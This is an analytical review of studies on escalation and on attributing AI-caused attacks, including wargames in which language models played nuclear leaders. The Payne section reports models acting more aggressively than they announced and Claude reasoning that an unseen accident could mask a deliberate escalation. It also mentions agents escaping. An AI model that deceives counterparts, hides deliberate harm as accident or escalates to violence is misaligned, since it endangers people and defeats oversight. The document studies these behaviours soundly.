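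The surveys disagree about how much the harm matters. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports that Leal and Musgrave found people wanted harsher retaliation as the harm increased, especially when an attack killed people. Billions of dollars in economic damage also produced strong demands for retaliation. Hedgecock and Sukin found no such effect. An AI company therefore can't safely assume that the public will overlook an incident because the damage was small.

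Researchers have also tested how people respond when the attacker is fairly obvious but won't admit it. In one experiment for *Denying the Obvious*, Americans read that Iran or Qatar had attacked US commercial ships. Everyone saw evidence that the country was responsible, but some read that it had claimed the attack and others that it had denied it. Denials significantly reduced the desire to escalate, although an earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon had found no significant effect. Sukin and Hedgecock argue in a separate article that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but milder.

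Victims may also be poor judges of doubtful evidence. *Can you have it both ways?* argues that an unclaimed attack angers its target, and that anger makes people feel certain and want somebody to blame. Third parties are less angry, so they are slower to draw a conclusion from the same evidence. If that is right, a victim's confidence shouldn't count as extra evidence against a suspect, and an investigator from a neutral country may judge the case better.

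All of these surveys used invented attacks, and the respondents wouldn't be the ones making the decision. A more basic limitation for AI incidents is that the treatments mainly concern who carried out the attack and whether they admit it. An AI company is likely to say that its agents did it but that nobody told them to. A public that responds well to a denial of involvement may not respond the same way to that explanation.

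### Experts and models after a fatal malfunction

In one study, the players did have to deal with a machine that had killed people by mistake. An early version of *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, with teams simulated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Players advised the US president during a confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan.

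1. Each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained.
2. The researchers then told every team that the president had used the weapon, that it hadn't performed as intended, and that it had killed members of the Chinese militia. In some games China wanted to escalate, and in others it wanted to keep the status quo.

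China's attitude affected what the experts recommended. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically clear effect, though accuracy may have had a small one. But the researchers didn't vary who had fired or whether the firing was intentional. All the players were on the side that owned the weapon, and they knew it had malfunctioned. Nobody played a Chinese leader who had to work out whether the killings were deliberate.

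GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4, the number was 8. With only 21 human teams, though, the comparison could easily have missed real differences. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. Simulations like these would therefore be a poor guide to how a particular leader would interpret an accident.

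The results are more useful as early evidence about where a machine's aggression comes from. Under the same instructions, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4, so that difference came from the model. Instructions also mattered. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on the boats 17 percentage points more often. It may have given the most weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list. An investigator who finds an order to avoid escalation in a deployer's prompt therefore can't assume that the prompt made the agent safer.

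Both models are obsolete, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison is still useful because it varies the model and the instructions separately.

### Stated intentions and hidden accidents

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a game that separates what a player says, what it chooses and what happens. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games.

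On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action. There were 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score that the models couldn't see, and counted an action as matching the announcement if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched the announcement | Action was more aggressive | Action was less aggressive |
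|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's announcements were less reliable at higher levels of conflict, which the averages don't show. At low levels its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at the two higher levels they were more aggressive than announced 70% and 60% of the time. An opponent that judged Claude by its early record would have kept trusting its announcements after they became less reliable.

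These announcements weren't costly signals in Fearon's sense, because a player risked only its reputation, and only if it broke its word. Payne is inconsistent about when opponents saw them. He describes them in one appendix as a way of communicating within a turn, but explains in another that opponents saw them only on the following turn, when they could also see the action. If the second account is right, an announcement could build or damage a reputation but couldn't warn opponents of the action in advance.

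Accidents make the game more relevant to AI agents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with one up to three steps more extreme. Only the player whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games, affecting about 7% of all choices. Payne may therefore have counted some accidents as deception, since one of his examples compares a player's announcement with its action after the software had changed it.

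In that example, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign against Gemini and chose exactly that. The accident rule then turned it into all-out nuclear war. Payne describes the sequence as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation to strike by surprise. The campaign was a big jump from the previous turn, but GPT-5.2 had announced it and did not choose the most extreme part of the attack. In another game, it chose a final warning and the software again raised this to all-out war. Payne explains this in the main text, yet writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war. If an author with a complete record of every decision can mistake an outcome for the player's intention, a government with a few network logs can do so much more easily.

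The models read their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and ignoring their circumstances, but it was often a reasonable guess. With an accident rate of 10%, if a player deliberately exceeds its announcements on 5% of turns, about 66% of the surprise escalations its opponent sees will be accidents. If it does so on 60% of turns, only about 6% will be. In one of Payne's examples, Gemini had seen Claude go beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns, so it had little reason to suspect an accident.

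The calculation implies that an AI company whose agents have often escaped by accident will find it easier to persuade people that the next attack was an accident too. That history could also help to conceal a deliberate attack. In the game, Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent didn't know about might help to disguise a later, intentional escalation.

No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne had prompted the models to consider doing so. They may have treated the opponent's uncertainty as an advantage, or predicted that the claim would achieve nothing, since a player that had escalated on purpose could say the same and nobody could check. States and companies are better placed to support such a claim, because they can show an investigator their records.

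*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that states set up an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in advance, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. An agreement covering commercial agents would also have to involve the companies behind them, because a company's government may know no more than the victim does.

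### Escalation from the model, the instructions or the game

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. (King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage in its headline for nuclear signalling, a milder result.) No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne mostly looks for the explanation in the models. He suggests, for example, that OpenAI's training gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline could overcome, though he accepts that he can't prove this from outside the company.

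The game's design may explain some of the escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding was likely to lose territory, and the models could see the territory change each turn. Players in one scenario were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, so when Gemini played him and called its unpredictability a tool, it was partly following the profile.

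But the model mattered too. In one scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne also notes that each model played both leaders and behaved in the same distinctive way in either role.

The effect of deadlines is uncertain. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 6% of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the story.

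League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still backed down. Finally, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

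| | Players set their own goals | The game set a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players described their own moves | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war | League and Dawson's third version: nuclear use |
| Players chose from a list of moves | Neither study | Payne: nuclear use in 20 of 21 games |

League and Dawson's results suggest that the goal matters, because once Red had a goal, free choice of moves didn't prevent nuclear use. But they didn't test a list of moves without a set goal. If players also used nuclear weapons in that version, the list might be enough by itself to explain nuclear use, because it offers so many ways to escalate. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause. They contrast their explanation with that of Panda and Reddie, who blame training text for containing much more about coercion than about backing down.

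These explanations point to different parties. A developer chooses the training text and shapes the model's habits, while a deployer sets the goal and decides which actions are available. If an agent attacks only when a disposition from training meets an aggressive goal, the disposition and the goal are both but-for causes. Neither study varied who had attacked or tested whether an opponent could recognise an accident, though Payne did hide the accidents from the other side. The studies can offer an investigator a way to examine what led the machine to act, by changing one thing at a time.

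League and Dawson propose doing this properly with a few hundred runs of one scenario. They would keep the model version fixed and vary whether the game sets a goal and whether it offers a list of moves. Repeating the runs would measure that model more precisely but wouldn't show whether other models behave the same way, so they would test several models later. They also warn that models sometimes recite history instead of reasoning about the situation. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. The countries in Payne's game resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so his models may also have drawn on Cold War writing. But the models played in different styles, which suggests they weren't simply copying it.

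The same comparison could help after a real attack. Investigators could give the deployer's instructions to several models, and then give the original model several sets of instructions. The case against the deployer would be stronger if every model attacked under its instructions, whereas an attack by only the original model would point more towards that model's developer. Investigators would need the exact version that was running at the time, and League and Dawson worry that companies may update their models even during a study. To show that an attack was an accident, a host would therefore have to preserve the model as well as the logs.
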